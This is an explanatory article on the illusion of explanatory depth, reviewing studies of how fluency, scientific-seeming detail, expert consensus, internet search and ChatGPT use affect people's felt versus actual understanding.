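# Illusions of understanding produced by fluent AI summaries and explanations

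## What is the illusion of explanatory depth, and how is it measured?

The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one can explain how something works in more detail than one can. For example, someone who has used zippers for years feels sure they know how one works until they have to explain it. To measure the illusion, researchers ask people to rate how well they understand zippers, write a step-by-step explanation of how one works, and then rate their understanding again. The explanations tend to break down around the slider, and people usually give a lower rating the second time.

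The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the effect in 2002. It is a type of illusion of understanding, an error in which people misjudge how much they, or the experts they rely on, understand. Large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from text and generate it, can now produce a readable summary or explanation of almost anything within seconds. A reader may then understand the subject or only feel that they do. Psychologists have tried to tell the two apart with methods derived from the zipper experiments, first for internet search and then for chatbots. Findings about AI that rely on these methods share their weaknesses.

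### Understanding and the feeling of it

Understanding something means being able to explain how or why it works, predict what would happen if it changed, and spot a wrong account of it. Someone who understands a zipper can explain why the slider joins the teeth in one direction and parts them in the other, predict what a missing tooth will do, and reject a claim that the teeth are magnetic. A person can know facts about zippers, such as their history or that many zippers carry the letters YKK, without being able to do any of this.

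Felt understanding is a person's own sense, usually given as a rating, of how well they understand something. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, argues that this sense often doesn't match actual understanding, and that scientists may be as prone to the mismatch as anyone else. Judging one's own knowledge is a separate skill, which psychologists call metacognition. They call judging one's understanding of a text metacomprehension, and commonly study it by collecting confidence ratings before, during or after reading, as *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text on a complex topic* (2025) describes.

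Such ratings take seconds, which is too little time for anyone to take stock of everything they know. People rely on quick cues, such as how familiar the thing is and how easily it comes to mind, according to Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. In one experiment they cite, most people, including many experts, could not accurately draw or pick out the position of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame. The same people may still ride well and notice a loose chain, so their understanding is partial, with gaps they have never had reason to examine.

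### The 2002 procedure

A rating of 5 out of 7 means little unless the rater knows what a 7 would look like, so Rozenblit and Keil began by teaching people the scale. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describes this training, and Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, set out what followed it:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale. The instructions showed, in words and pictures, what explanations of a crossbow would look like at a 1, a 4 and a 7.
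2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, among them a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, in which a chain of causes had to connect the steps.
4. They answered a diagnostic question about each of the four, one that they could not answer correctly without understanding the mechanism. For a lock, the question might be how to pick it.
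5. They read an expert's explanation of the mechanism.

Participants rated their understanding again after writing an explanation, after answering a diagnostic question, and after reading an expert's explanation. The drop in ratings from before writing to just after became the standard indicator of the illusion.

In two of the 2002 studies, ratings fell by about half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.49), according to a calculation that Gaviria and Corredor report. In their own experiment, 255 Colombian students rated their understanding of eight events in the country's recent history and then explained one of them. Their ratings fell by 0.99 points on the 7-point scale, a larger effect (d = 0.66), and the fall was clear for seven of the eight events. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices in three preregistered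 studies (researchers filed the plans in advance) with 607 people in total. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, recorded smaller falls of 0.2 to 0.4 points for the item a person had explained. The effect appears reliably, but its size varies and seems to depend a good deal on the topic and the instructions.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people's ratings of their own understanding fell little or not at all when the questions were about facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Part of the reason is that people can check whether they know a fact by trying to recall it. If they try to name the capital of Peru, either Lima comes to mind or nothing does. They can also run through a routine procedure in memory. But hardly anyone has had to explain how a zipper works, so most people have no past failures to judge by. They do have a rough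 theory of what kind of thing a zipper is, and according to Keil, they mistake being able to place a mechanism in its general category for being able to explain it in detail.

Visible parts may add to the error. Rozenblit and Keil found that initial ratings rose with the ratio of a device's visible parts to its hidden ones. People can work out much of a mechanism by looking at the device, and may mistake this for knowledge they hold in memory. The correlation is hard to interpret, though, because devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have fewer parts, as Zemla and Corral point out, and may simply be easier to understand.

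Later evidence suggests that the illusion is not limited to mechanisms. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, includes an experiment in which people showed the illusion for familiar film plots. People still showed no illusion for common procedures.

### Three measures

The drop in self-rating is one of three ways researchers look for a gap between felt and actual understanding. It is a person's rating of their own understanding before explaining something, minus their rating afterward. The measure is easy to collect and works for any topic because it needs no answer key, but this also means that nobody has checked what the person knows. Researchers usually infer that the second rating is more accurate, because the person has just seen how well they could explain the topic. However, the person may have overcorrected,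 and Meyers and colleagues raise the possibility that their real knowledge lies around the average of the two ratings.

To measure overestimation, researchers ask people to predict their score on a test, then subtract the score they actually earn. A positive difference means the person expected too much. Psychologists call the match between such estimates and measured performance calibration. The result depends heavily on the test's difficulty, since a hard test will make almost anybody look overconfident. Comparing strong and weak performers can also produce a statistical artefact. The lowest scorers on any test include some people who had bad luck, and their predictions will look inflated for that reason alone. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, this accounts for some of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of most non-experts to overestimate their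 abilities, though researchers still dispute how much.

Researchers can also measure whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. They collect a confidence rating with every answer and subtract the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones. This matters because readers who feel less sure of their mistakes know what to look up. *How causal information affects decisions* reports a related comparison, between different people rather than among one person's answers. On a question about diabetes, people who called themselves very confident had nearly six times the odds of being right as those who called themselves somewhat confident, whether or not they had seen a causal diagram. On a question about body weight, the odds were only two to three times as high, and the difference could be due to chance. Participants rated their confidence after answering,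 and trying to answer may have taught them something about what they knew.

To illustrate the differences, suppose Maria has read a page on how a refrigerator cools. She rates her understanding at 5 out of 7 and predicts she will get six of ten test questions right. Then she writes an explanation, gets stuck at the compressor, and lowers her rating to 3. She gets six questions right on the test. Her confidence averages 58% on her right answers and 63% on her wrong ones.

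| Measure | Maria's result | What a researcher would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Drop after explaining | 5 − 3 = 2 points | She had a large illusion of explanatory depth |
| Predicted minus actual score | 6 − 6 = 0 | She judged her knowledge exactly right |
| Confidence when right minus when wrong | 58 − 63 = −5 percentage points | She cannot tell her mistakes from her knowledge |

These results are all valid. Maria may recognize a correct answer on a test that she could not have produced on her own, which would explain why the drop and the score diverge. A person can also know how many of their answers are right without knowing which ones. So if a study reports only one of the three numbers, whether it finds an illusion in a given reader can depend on which number it reports.

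### Other readings of the drop

The usual account is that ratings drop because people discover gaps in their knowledge as they write. Other possible causes include regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be closer to the average when repeated. A person who carelessly ticks 7 will probably tick a lower number next time, whether or not they write an explanation in between.

Regression to the mean seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. It lowers high ratings but also raises low ones, so a group's average should stay roughly the same unless the researchers selected items with high first ratings. In the second experiment by Meyers and colleagues, the average started at about 3.5, already below the midpoint of the scale, and still fell. Wilson had people do the task twice, a week apart, and found that explaining lowered ratings again in the second session, by more than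 in the first. If the first drop had been a one-time regression towards the average, ratings should have dropped little in the second session.

People may also rate themselves higher the first time anyone asks, an effect researchers call initial elevation. It does not affect every kind of question. *No initial elevation on personality self reports* reports finding no such effect for personality. Measuring how much of the drop comes from rating twice requires a group that rates twice without explaining anything. Meyers and colleagues had such a group copy out a description of a bedroom. In all three of their experiments, they also asked everyone who did explain something to re-rate every item on the list, including the ones they had not explained.

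| Average fall in rating (7-point scale) | Item the person explained | Items the person did not explain | People who copied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: six devices | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| Experiment 2: six devices | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 3: devices, nature, policy | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Copying a paragraph about a bedroom lowered people's ratings of how well they understood zippers and helicopters. In Experiment 2, this accounts for roughly half the effect. The remaining drop for the explained item was barely significant (p = .046, one-tailed), and in Experiment 3 ratings of the explained item fell only 0.06 points more than the copiers' ratings did. Any study that reports a drop without such a comparison group probably overstates the effect of explaining.

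The results in the middle column are odder. Explaining a helicopter made people less sure about zippers, and in Experiment 3, which mixed domains, explaining one kind of thing lowered ratings for the others. Wilson had people explain six of twelve devices and also found that ratings fell more for the devices they had not explained. Ratings for unexplained things should not fall if the drop comes only from discovering particular gaps. People who explained a speedometer in Experiment 3 rated their understanding of speedometers higher afterwards and everything else lower. Meyers and colleagues offer two explanations. People may hold many separate illusions and generalize from one humbling experience to the rest, or the illusion may just be overconfidence. Their data don't show which is right. Either way, a fall in someone's rating for a topic is weaker evidence about their understanding of that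 topic than it appears.

A change in how people interpret "understand" does not seem to explain much of the fall in ratings. People may interpret the word loosely before writing, then apply a stricter standard to the same knowledge after being asked for a complete causal chain. The crossbow training was meant to prevent this. Meyers and colleagues left it out of their first experiment, and in their second they told people at both ratings to judge their ability to state how each step causes the next. The rating for the explained item fell by 0.39 in the first experiment and 0.36 in the second, though the comparison is rough because the samples were different.

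A more interesting version of this worry is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. Somebody who asks of a new speaker "how does this work?" generally wants to know which button to press. Zemla and Corral tested the idea by asking 329 students how well they understood 41 devices. Half the students saw each device whole and half saw it opened up or in pieces. Ratings averaged 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for the exposed ones, and they were lower with the parts on show for 40 of the 41. (The exception was a spray bottle, for which the pictures made almost no difference.)

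A gap of more than a point is large compared with other effects in this literature, but the pictures may have worked by showing people parts they did not recognize. In a second experiment, with 381 students, Zemla and Corral therefore replaced the pictures with unrelated true-or-false statements, one paired with each rating. Some students judged statements about mechanisms, such as whether scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Others judged statements about purposes, such as what people use alarm clocks for. Ratings averaged 4.84 after the mechanism statements, 5.10 after the purpose statements, and 5.11 among students who saw no statements. The similarity of the last two averages fits the idea that people think about use unless something prompts them otherwise. However, the mechanism statements were also harder, and answering hard questions might by itself lower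 people's confidence.

Confusion between use and mechanism cannot fully account for the results, because Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, which have no user. The illusion was somewhat smaller for these phenomena, though the difference just missed statistical significance, and they concluded that the confusion was a small factor. It is also debatable whether this confusion is an alternative to the illusion. People who have been through the crossbow training know that the question is about mechanism, so if they answer a question about use anyway, the confusion has led them to misjudge their understanding.

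If the first rating is a snap judgment, haste might also inflate it. Gaviria and Corredor had half their students make each rating within four seconds while remembering a pattern of four boxes and two nonsense syllables. The other half had an easier pattern and no time limit. The hurried group showed a somewhat larger illusion, but the difference fell short of significance (p = .06). In unplanned, exploratory analyses, students who did worse on the memory tasks showed larger drops in their ratings, and students who did better on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers showed smaller ones. These results are suggestive, but they don't show whether the memory load mattered or whether people with better working memory judge themselves more accurately anyway.

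Asking people to reflect before they rate their understanding has worked better. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on nine studies in which participants spent a few seconds considering whether they could explain an object to an expert, step by step and without gaps, before rating how well they understood it. This lowered their ratings almost as much as typing out a full explanation did. Meyers and colleagues suspect that part of this drop, too, comes from rating twice.

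### From zippers to public policy

Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers, Craig Fox and Steven Sloman applied the method to politics in their 2013 paper *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*. People rated how well they understood various policies. Some then explained how a policy would work, while others listed reasons for it, and everyone rated their understanding again. Explaining the mechanism lowered the ratings, but listing reasons did not, as Zemla and Corral recount. Both groups thought and wrote about the policy between the two ratings, so neither rating twice nor the effort of writing can explain the difference.

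Fernbach and colleagues also made the bolder claim that people who had tried to explain a policy then took more moderate positions on it. In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported three preregistered failures to replicate that result. The drop in felt understanding is better supported, and Gaviria and Corredor list the consequences of policy proposals among the subjects for which other researchers have reproduced it. People can evidently discover that they do not know how a policy would work and still support it as strongly as before.

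Failing to explain something may still change whom people listen to. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion*, Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020) asked people to explain economic issues, such as how trade with China affects the US economy, and then told them the consensus view of either economists or the public. After a failed explanation, people moved further towards the economists' consensus than towards an identical consensus of the public. This preference was absent without the explanation task, but it appeared even when people had failed to explain how a helicopter takes off. Meyers and colleagues suspect that experts ordinarily have little to offer many non-experts, who feel they understand trade merely because economists do.

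## Why do fluent text and easy access feel like understanding?

If people judge their own understanding by quick cues, anything that strengthens a cue without adding knowledge should make them feel they understand more than they do. Researchers have studied four such influences: how easy the material is to take in, whether an explanation looks scientific, whether somebody else understands the subject, and how easy the answer is to get. None of the experiments involved a chatbot, but each influence suggests how people might respond to one.

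### Ease

Fluency is how easily a person takes in a text or a talk. Shana Carpenter, Miko Wilford, Nate Kornell and Kellie Mullaney tested its effect in 2013 by showing students a short video in which an instructor explained why calico cats are nearly always female. In one version, the instructor stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke smoothly. In the other, the same instructor hunched over notes and read the same words haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember much more of the explanation than those who saw the halting one, but they remembered about as much.

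Both groups heard the same words, so the content cannot explain the difference in confidence. But the test measured only recall, not whether students could work out which kittens could be calico.

Later versions of the experiment gave mixed results. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, found the result stated in the title. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, used a 22-minute lecture and found that students rated the fluent instructor more highly but were not, overall, more confident that they had learned the material. Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, found that a lecturer's fluency can affect students' test performance as well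 as their expectations. If students sometimes learn more from fluent lecturers, some of their extra confidence is justified.

Other researchers have varied simpler features, such as a text's font. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* (2016) argues that such contrived effects are unlikely to make students study worse outside the laboratory. It recommends studying more realistic differences, like those between Carpenter's instructors.

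*Can Italians Understand Spanish?* reports that listeners overestimated how well they grasped a speaker's intent more when the language was close to their own. Native Italian speakers did this more with Spanish than with Northern Jiangsu Chinese, and the reverse was true for native Mandarin speakers. Italian speakers do understand some Spanish, so their confidence has a basis, but they understand less than they think.

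These experiments mostly kept the content the same and changed how easy it was to take in. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, changed the content and kept the presentation similar. They made two videos about force, each just over two minutes long, with the same voice, the same stick figures and similarly simple language. One video correctly taught that a force makes an object accelerate. The other taught the common misconception that a moving object has force stored in it and stops when the force runs out. They randomly assigned 149 trainee primary teachers, most of whom had done little physics at school, to watch one of them.

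| | Video with the misconception | Correct video |
|---|---|---|
| Belief of understanding (1 = strongest, 5 = weakest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |
| Correct physics, score out of 1, before and after | 0.48 → 0.50 | 0.45 → 0.63 |
| Misconception, score out of 1, before and after | 0.34 → 0.65 | 0.33 → 0.35 |

Kulgemeyer and Wittwer expected students who watched the incorrect physics video to believe more strongly that they understood the topic, because the video matched everyday experience, such as a bicycle stopping when the rider stops pedaling. Instead, the belief was equally strong in both groups, so the students' confidence did not indicate whether the physics they had learned was correct.

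The experiment can't show that ease caused the confidence, because nobody watched a video that was hard to follow. The belief scale also mixes felt understanding with opinions of the video, such as whether its examples were well chosen. Students may trust a video more when researchers show it to them than when they find it online. But popularity online is little safeguard against errors. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer describe a German YouTube video that suggests cars have "a lot of force". It had nearly 600,000 views and about 49 likes for every dislike.

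### The look of a good explanation

A text can also feel explanatory because it resembles explanations the reader has found convincing. In 2008 Deena Skolnick Weisberg, Frank Keil and three colleagues tested this with irrelevant neuroscience. One of their 18 topics was the "curse of knowledge", the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which just restates the finding. Some participants read versions that also attributed the curse to frontal lobe circuitry that brain scans had linked to self-knowledge, a detail that added nothing to either explanation.

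The researchers gave the task to 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups found the good explanations more satisfying than the bad ones. Adding the neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with it.

The effect has held up fairly well. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) tested 430 people online and found that the extra sentence raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. They also cite Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. Several of the studies they review found that length alone doesn't explain the effect.

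This tendency holds only on average. Between 2008 and 2022, Väth and colleagues also gave the curse-of-knowledge item to 887 biology and biochemistry students in class. Adding neuroscience seemed to lower ratings of the good explanation, which averaged 0.83 without it and 0.28 with it on a scale from −2 to 2. In the online study, switching topics changed the ratings about as much as switching from a bad explanation to a good one.

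In *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, Farah and Hook found little evidence that brain images, as distinct from brain vocabulary, are unusually persuasive. They pointed out that the 2008 experiment sometimes cited for this claim used only text.

The appeal of neuroscience may be one case of a wider preference for reductive explanations, which refer to smaller parts or more fundamental processes. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, describe an earlier experiment in which they added irrelevant language from the next more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. People rated these explanations more highly across six fields, and the effect was somewhat stronger when neuroscience was added to explanations in psychology. They also cite an experiment by Kimmo Eriksson in which bogus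 mathematics had a similar effect, making people think more highly of abstracts about biology and social science.

Psychologists often say that people also prefer simple, broad explanations, which use few causes to account for many observations. The evidence on simplicity is mixed. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor list experiments in which people preferred explanations that were longer, included more causes, or added an empty label for the phenomenon. These preferences may be compatible, since a writer can spend several paragraphs on one root cause and give it a name.

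All of this evidence is limited because participants rated how good or satisfying an explanation was, not how well they understood the subject. Someone may be impressed by an account of frontal lobe circuitry and still know that they could not repeat it. A pleasing explanation probably also makes people feel they understand the subject better, but these experiments did not measure that.

### Borrowed understanding

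Most people get by without knowing how vaccines or power grids work because other people know. Psychologists call a group whose members rely on each other's knowledge a community of knowledge. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb proposed in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016) that people in such a community fail to separate their own knowledge from everyone else's.

Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) tested the idea with invented phenomena, such as a rock that glows without a light source and a weather system that rains helium. Participants read a brief description of a phenomenon. Some read that scientists understood it, others that scientists did not yet understand it. They then rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. Among the 69 participants in the first experiment, ratings averaged 2.42 when scientists were said to understand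 the phenomenon and 1.79 when they were not. The descriptions did not explain the phenomena, so the difference could not reflect knowledge.

Sloman and Rabb then tried to rule out other explanations. In the second experiment, the average was 1.93 when the scientists understood the phenomenon and could share their knowledge, 1.77 when they understood it but could not share their knowledge because it was a government secret, and 1.63 when they did not understand it. In the third, the effect was just as strong for phenomena described as hard to understand, where people should feel less pressure to claim understanding. In the fourth, the researchers reminded participants that a description is not an explanation, and a smaller difference remained. Rabb, Han and Sloman (2020), in *How others drive our sense of understanding of policies*, extended the method to issues such as climate change, and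 American liberals and conservatives responded equally.

But Sloman and Rabb compared only cases where experts understand a phenomenon with cases where they don't, so the difference might arise because people gain confidence in the first case or because they lose it in the second. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan (2020), in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, added a neutral version that did not mention whether experts understood, and tested it on Chinese students. They predicted that ratings in the neutral version would match those for phenomena that experts did not understand.

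| Average self-rating (1 to 7) | Experts understand | No information | Experts do not understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloman and Rabb, Experiment 1 | 2.42 | not tested | 1.79 |
| Sloman and Rabb, Experiment 2 | 1.93 | not tested | 1.63 |
| Sloman and Rabb, Experiment 4 | 2.10 | not tested | 1.90 |
| Fullerton and colleagues | 2.88 | 2.78 | 2.60 |

Ratings in the neutral condition were significantly higher than when experts were said to be baffled, and not significantly lower than when experts were said to understand. *The Contagious Sense of Understanding Effect* reports the same pattern in three larger experiments with 1,080 people in total, for both policies and invented phenomena. Hearing that experts are baffled lowers people's sense of understanding, but hearing that experts understand does not detectably raise it.

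This is a serious problem for the original claim that understanding is contagious, though a weaker claim may survive. People who read a neutral report about a glowing rock may assume that some geologist can explain it. If so, they have already borrowed the geologist's understanding, and being told that experts understand the rock would make no difference. A simpler explanation is that people take experts' failure as a sign that the subject is harder than it looks, and the experiments cannot distinguish between the two. Either way, the effects are small, and hardly anyone in these studies felt that they understood the rock well.

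### Access mistaken for possession

The secrecy result suggests that it matters whether people could get an explanation. The internet gives nearly everyone access to explanations. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked whether people who use it come to count what they can look up as something they know.

Fisher describes the common plan of their nine experiments. Half the participants looked up answers to questions such as why the moon has phases or how a zipper works. The other half received the answers they would have found online. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help, and the people who had searched rated themselves higher.

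Switching topics helps rule out real learning as the explanation. Reading about the moon might improve someone's understanding of the moon, so a higher self-rating on that topic could be accurate, but it should not improve their understanding of why cheese has holes. In follow-up experiments, searching raised self-ratings even when people found nothing useful, so new knowledge cannot be the cause. Fisher concludes that people mistake knowledge they can access for knowledge they have.

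Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the difference in confidence between people who searched for explanations and people who only read them. Pictures on the web pages did not account for the difference. In the last of four experiments, some participants did not search but saw a list of search results, with a short preview of each page, before reading the explanations. They were as confident as the people who had searched.

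Eliseev and Marsh suggest that glimpsing a text makes it feel familiar when people read it properly a moment later. If so, the effect has more to do with fluency than with access. But a preview can't easily explain why Fisher's searchers became more confident even when they found nothing useful. Fluency and access may both contribute, or the searchers may have felt competent after using a search engine.

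Fisher, Goddu and Keil did not check whether anyone could explain the topics, so they could show that searching raises confidence but not that it produces overconfidence. Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, later had 166 people write explanations in their own words, some with the internet and some without. Participants rated their confidence before and after each answer on a 7-point scale, and two raters scored the answers from 0 to 7. Before writing, people overestimated their answers by 0.60 points when they could use the internet and by 0.25 when they could not. The difference was small and reached significance only in a one-tailed test (p = .031).

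Mattes and Pieschl then showed people the scoring rubric, which gave the highest score only to answers that explained how all the important elements interact. Overestimation with the internet fell to about zero. The answers did not improve, so the rubric had changed people's confidence. Much of the apparent overconfidence may have arisen because people didn't know how much a good explanation should contain. In the zipper experiments, by contrast, clearer instructions barely changed the illusion. But the tasks differed, since Mattes and Pieschl's participants judged an answer they would write with the internet open, whereas Fisher's judged what they could explain alone.

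*Information without knowledge* (Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, 2021) provides the most direct evidence of a gap between how much people think they have learned and how much they have. In five experiments, people studied for a quiz either by searching for information or by receiving the same information directly. The searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material. The researchers argue that searching reminds people they can find the information again, so they store less of it. Searching might also just take attention away from reading.

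### Whether to trust the feeling

The philosopher J. D. Trout has argued since 2002 that a sense of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation is good. In his view, a good explanation is an accurate one, and the pleasant feeling of having grasped it does not make it any better. He attributes much of the feeling to overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable after learning it. People usually read an explanation when they already know what happened, so an account that leads to the right outcome can seem convincing even if it gets the causes wrong.

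The physics videos illustrate this, since students felt the same after a true account and a false one. But a biased signal can still be informative. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high still shows which of two people is heavier. In the neuroscience experiments, people with no training rated real explanations above empty ones, whether or not the text mentioned the brain. The difference was modest (0.89 against 0.20 in the online study by Väth and colleagues, on a scale from −3 to 3).

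The liking for reductive explanations is also partly reasonable. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor asked 82 people which methods would help scientists investigate various phenomena. They mostly chose methods from the same field or the next more basic one, such as chemistry for biology. They chose neuroscience somewhat too often, but otherwise had a reasonable sense of how the sciences fit together. The sense that someone else understands a subject can also be useful. Wilkenfeld (2016) found that people are more willing to defer to those they see as understanding a subject, and suggests that this may help them find experts.

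The feeling of understanding is therefore often a useful guide, particularly for people whose beliefs about a subject are roughly right, because an explanation that fits those beliefs has a fair chance of being true. It was a poor guide for the trainee teachers because everyday experience of moving objects suggests the wrong physics, and they had little else to check the video against.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen proposes in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that people often treat a feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought about a question for long enough. They need some signal like this because nobody has time to investigate everything. Anyone who can produce the feeling artificially can then get people to stop asking questions too early. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which make a confusing world suddenly seem to make sense, and the metrics of large institutions,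 which replace a difficult judgment with a number.

Nguyen's concern remains even if the feeling of clarity is a useful guide. The more people can rely on that feeling in ordinary life, the more they will rely on it, and the more a manipulator gains by faking it. This can also happen without a manipulator. If a company keeps whichever version of a text its readers find most satisfying, it may end up with texts that feel clearer than they should, without anyone intending it.

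There is less evidence that clarity makes people stop inquiring. One statement on Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's belief scale was "I do not need to learn more on the concept of force", so their results give some indication that a false explanation can make people feel they have learned enough. But they only asked students about further learning and did not check whether the students did any. Mattes and Pieschl suspect that overconfident people give up on a task too soon, but they could not test this properly because they limited everyone to 15 minutes per question.

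### Predictions for AI text

A chatbot's answer tends to combine all four influences. It reads smoothly, often uses technical vocabulary, comes from a system that people may credit with expertise, and arrives within seconds. If people rate their understanding more highly after using a chatbot, the rating alone won't show which influence was responsible. To find out, an experiment has to change one influence while keeping the others the same.

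| Proposed cause | What it predicts for AI text | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ease | A smoother version of the same answer raises felt understanding | Smooth and clumsy versions get equal ratings |
| Scientific look | Irrelevant technical detail raises felt understanding, mostly among non-experts | Detail helps only when it explains something |
| Borrowed understanding | Felt understanding falls when the AI states that nobody knows the answer | Such a statement makes no difference |
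| Access | People who ask the chatbot rate themselves higher than people who read the same answer, even on unrelated topics | Askers and readers give equal ratings |

Two accounts of the search effect make different predictions about chatbots. If search raises confidence because people glimpse a page before they read it, a chatbot that gives a single answer with no list of results should raise confidence less than a search engine does. If people mistake access to information for knowledge of it, a chatbot should raise confidence at least as much, because getting an explanation from a chatbot takes even less work.

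Higher ratings of understanding are an illusion only if actual understanding has not risen to match, so a good experiment also needs a test that people take without the AI. A clear AI explanation that raises both ratings and test scores would be a success. Testing Nguyen's argument requires measuring what readers do next. If he is right, people who get a clearer answer should ask fewer follow-up questions and open fewer of the sources, even when the answer is wrong.

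## Does asking a chatbot enlarge the illusion?

Few researchers have directly tested whether asking a chatbot enlarges the illusion, and their results are mixed. In one experiment, students asked ChatGPT for an explanation and then tried to write their own. Their self-ratings fell further than those of students who had read the same text without asking for it. In two other experiments, people who had used ChatGPT were less confident about explaining new topics than people who had not. The samples were fairly small, but the bigger problem is that the researchers measured different things and compared ChatGPT users with different groups.

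### Asking for a text or just reading it

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, divided 102 university students at random into three groups and gave them all the same four questions. El Ciudadano's *Engaging with ChatGPT May Enhance Learning Illusions in University Students* (2026) lists the topics: leap years, glassmaking, zippers and the phases of the Moon. The researchers had ChatGPT-4.5 write a detailed explanation for each question in advance. The experiment then went as follows:

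1. One group put the questions to a customized ChatGPT, which returned the prepared explanations. A second group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from. The third group got nothing.
2. Everyone rated, on a 7-point scale, how good an explanation they could give.
3. They wrote their explanations.
4. They read over what they had written and rated it, a detail that comes from El Ciudadano's *Interactuar con ChatGPT puede aumentar la ilusión de aprendizaje en estudiantes universitarios* (2026).

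The study measured the illusion as the drop from the first rating to the second. The drop was 0.54 points larger among students who had asked ChatGPT than among the readers (p = .030), and 0.90 points larger than among those who got no text (p < .001). Both estimates have a standard error of 0.25, so the true difference between the ChatGPT group and the readers could be anywhere from almost nothing to about one point.

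Subtracting one estimate from the other suggests the readers' ratings fell about 0.36 points more than those of students with no text. If the standard error is similar, a difference that size could easily be chance. So there is some evidence that asking for an AI text enlarges the illusion, but no clear evidence that merely reading one does.

Two independent raters also scored the explanations, and El Ciudadano reports the averages.

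| | Asked ChatGPT | Read the same texts | Got no text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in self-rating, compared with the ChatGPT group | – | 0.54 points smaller | 0.90 points smaller |
| Raters' score for the explanation (1 to 4) | 2.47 | 2.75 | 1.8 |

The students who asked ChatGPT wrote much better explanations than those who got nothing, but they gained about 70% as much as the readers did from the same words. El Día's newspaper report, *Estudiar usando ChatGPT genera una falsa sensación de conocimiento*, rightly notes that the researchers do not conclude that ChatGPT harms learning.

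The preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* backs up the raters' scores with an analysis of the writing. The askers' explanations averaged 43.8 words and the readers' 59.6. The readers also used a more varied vocabulary and stayed closer to the original text. These are weak signs of understanding, because a student can repeat phrases from a text without grasping it, and a short answer can be a good one. The students also had to explain only what they had just read. They didn't have to predict what a zipper with a missing tooth would do or find a mistake in someone else's explanation of the Moon.

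### What the identical texts rule out

Askers and readers got the same words, so the text's fluency, technical tone or accuracy cannot explain the difference between them. This is a better test than comparing a chatbot's answer with a textbook page, where all of these would vary at once. Rating twice cannot explain the difference either, since all three groups did that.

Asking might explain the difference. Typing a question into ChatGPT may raise confidence, as searching the internet did in Fisher, Goddu and Keil's 2015 experiments. It may also remind students that they can ask again, so they try less hard to remember the answer.

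But the askers also knew that the text came from ChatGPT, while the readers did not. Students who know that an answer came from a chatbot may trust it more, or skim it as they usually skim such answers. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of asking. To separate them, a fourth group could read the texts on a screen, under a label that credits ChatGPT. If this group's ratings fell as far as the askers' did, the drop would be due to the label rather than to asking.

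A third possibility is that students who have to type a question and wait for a reply read the reply less carefully than students who have only a page to read. This would account for the askers' poorer explanations, but it would have little to do with AI, since a clumsy website might have the same effect.

The comparison with students who got no text is harder to interpret. Those students probably gave lower first ratings because they had not just read about glass or leap years, so their ratings had less room to fall. This may explain part of the 0.90-point difference.

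### High hopes or poor explanations

The askers' ratings fell by 0.54 points more than the readers' did, which could have happened in two ways. Suppose the readers expected to write an explanation worth a 5 and then gave what they wrote a 4. The askers may have expected a 5.54 and given themselves a 4, in which case asking ChatGPT inflated their confidence. Or they may have expected a 5, like the readers, and given themselves a 3.46. In that case, asking ChatGPT didn't affect their confidence, but they learned less and didn't notice until they read over their own poor explanations.

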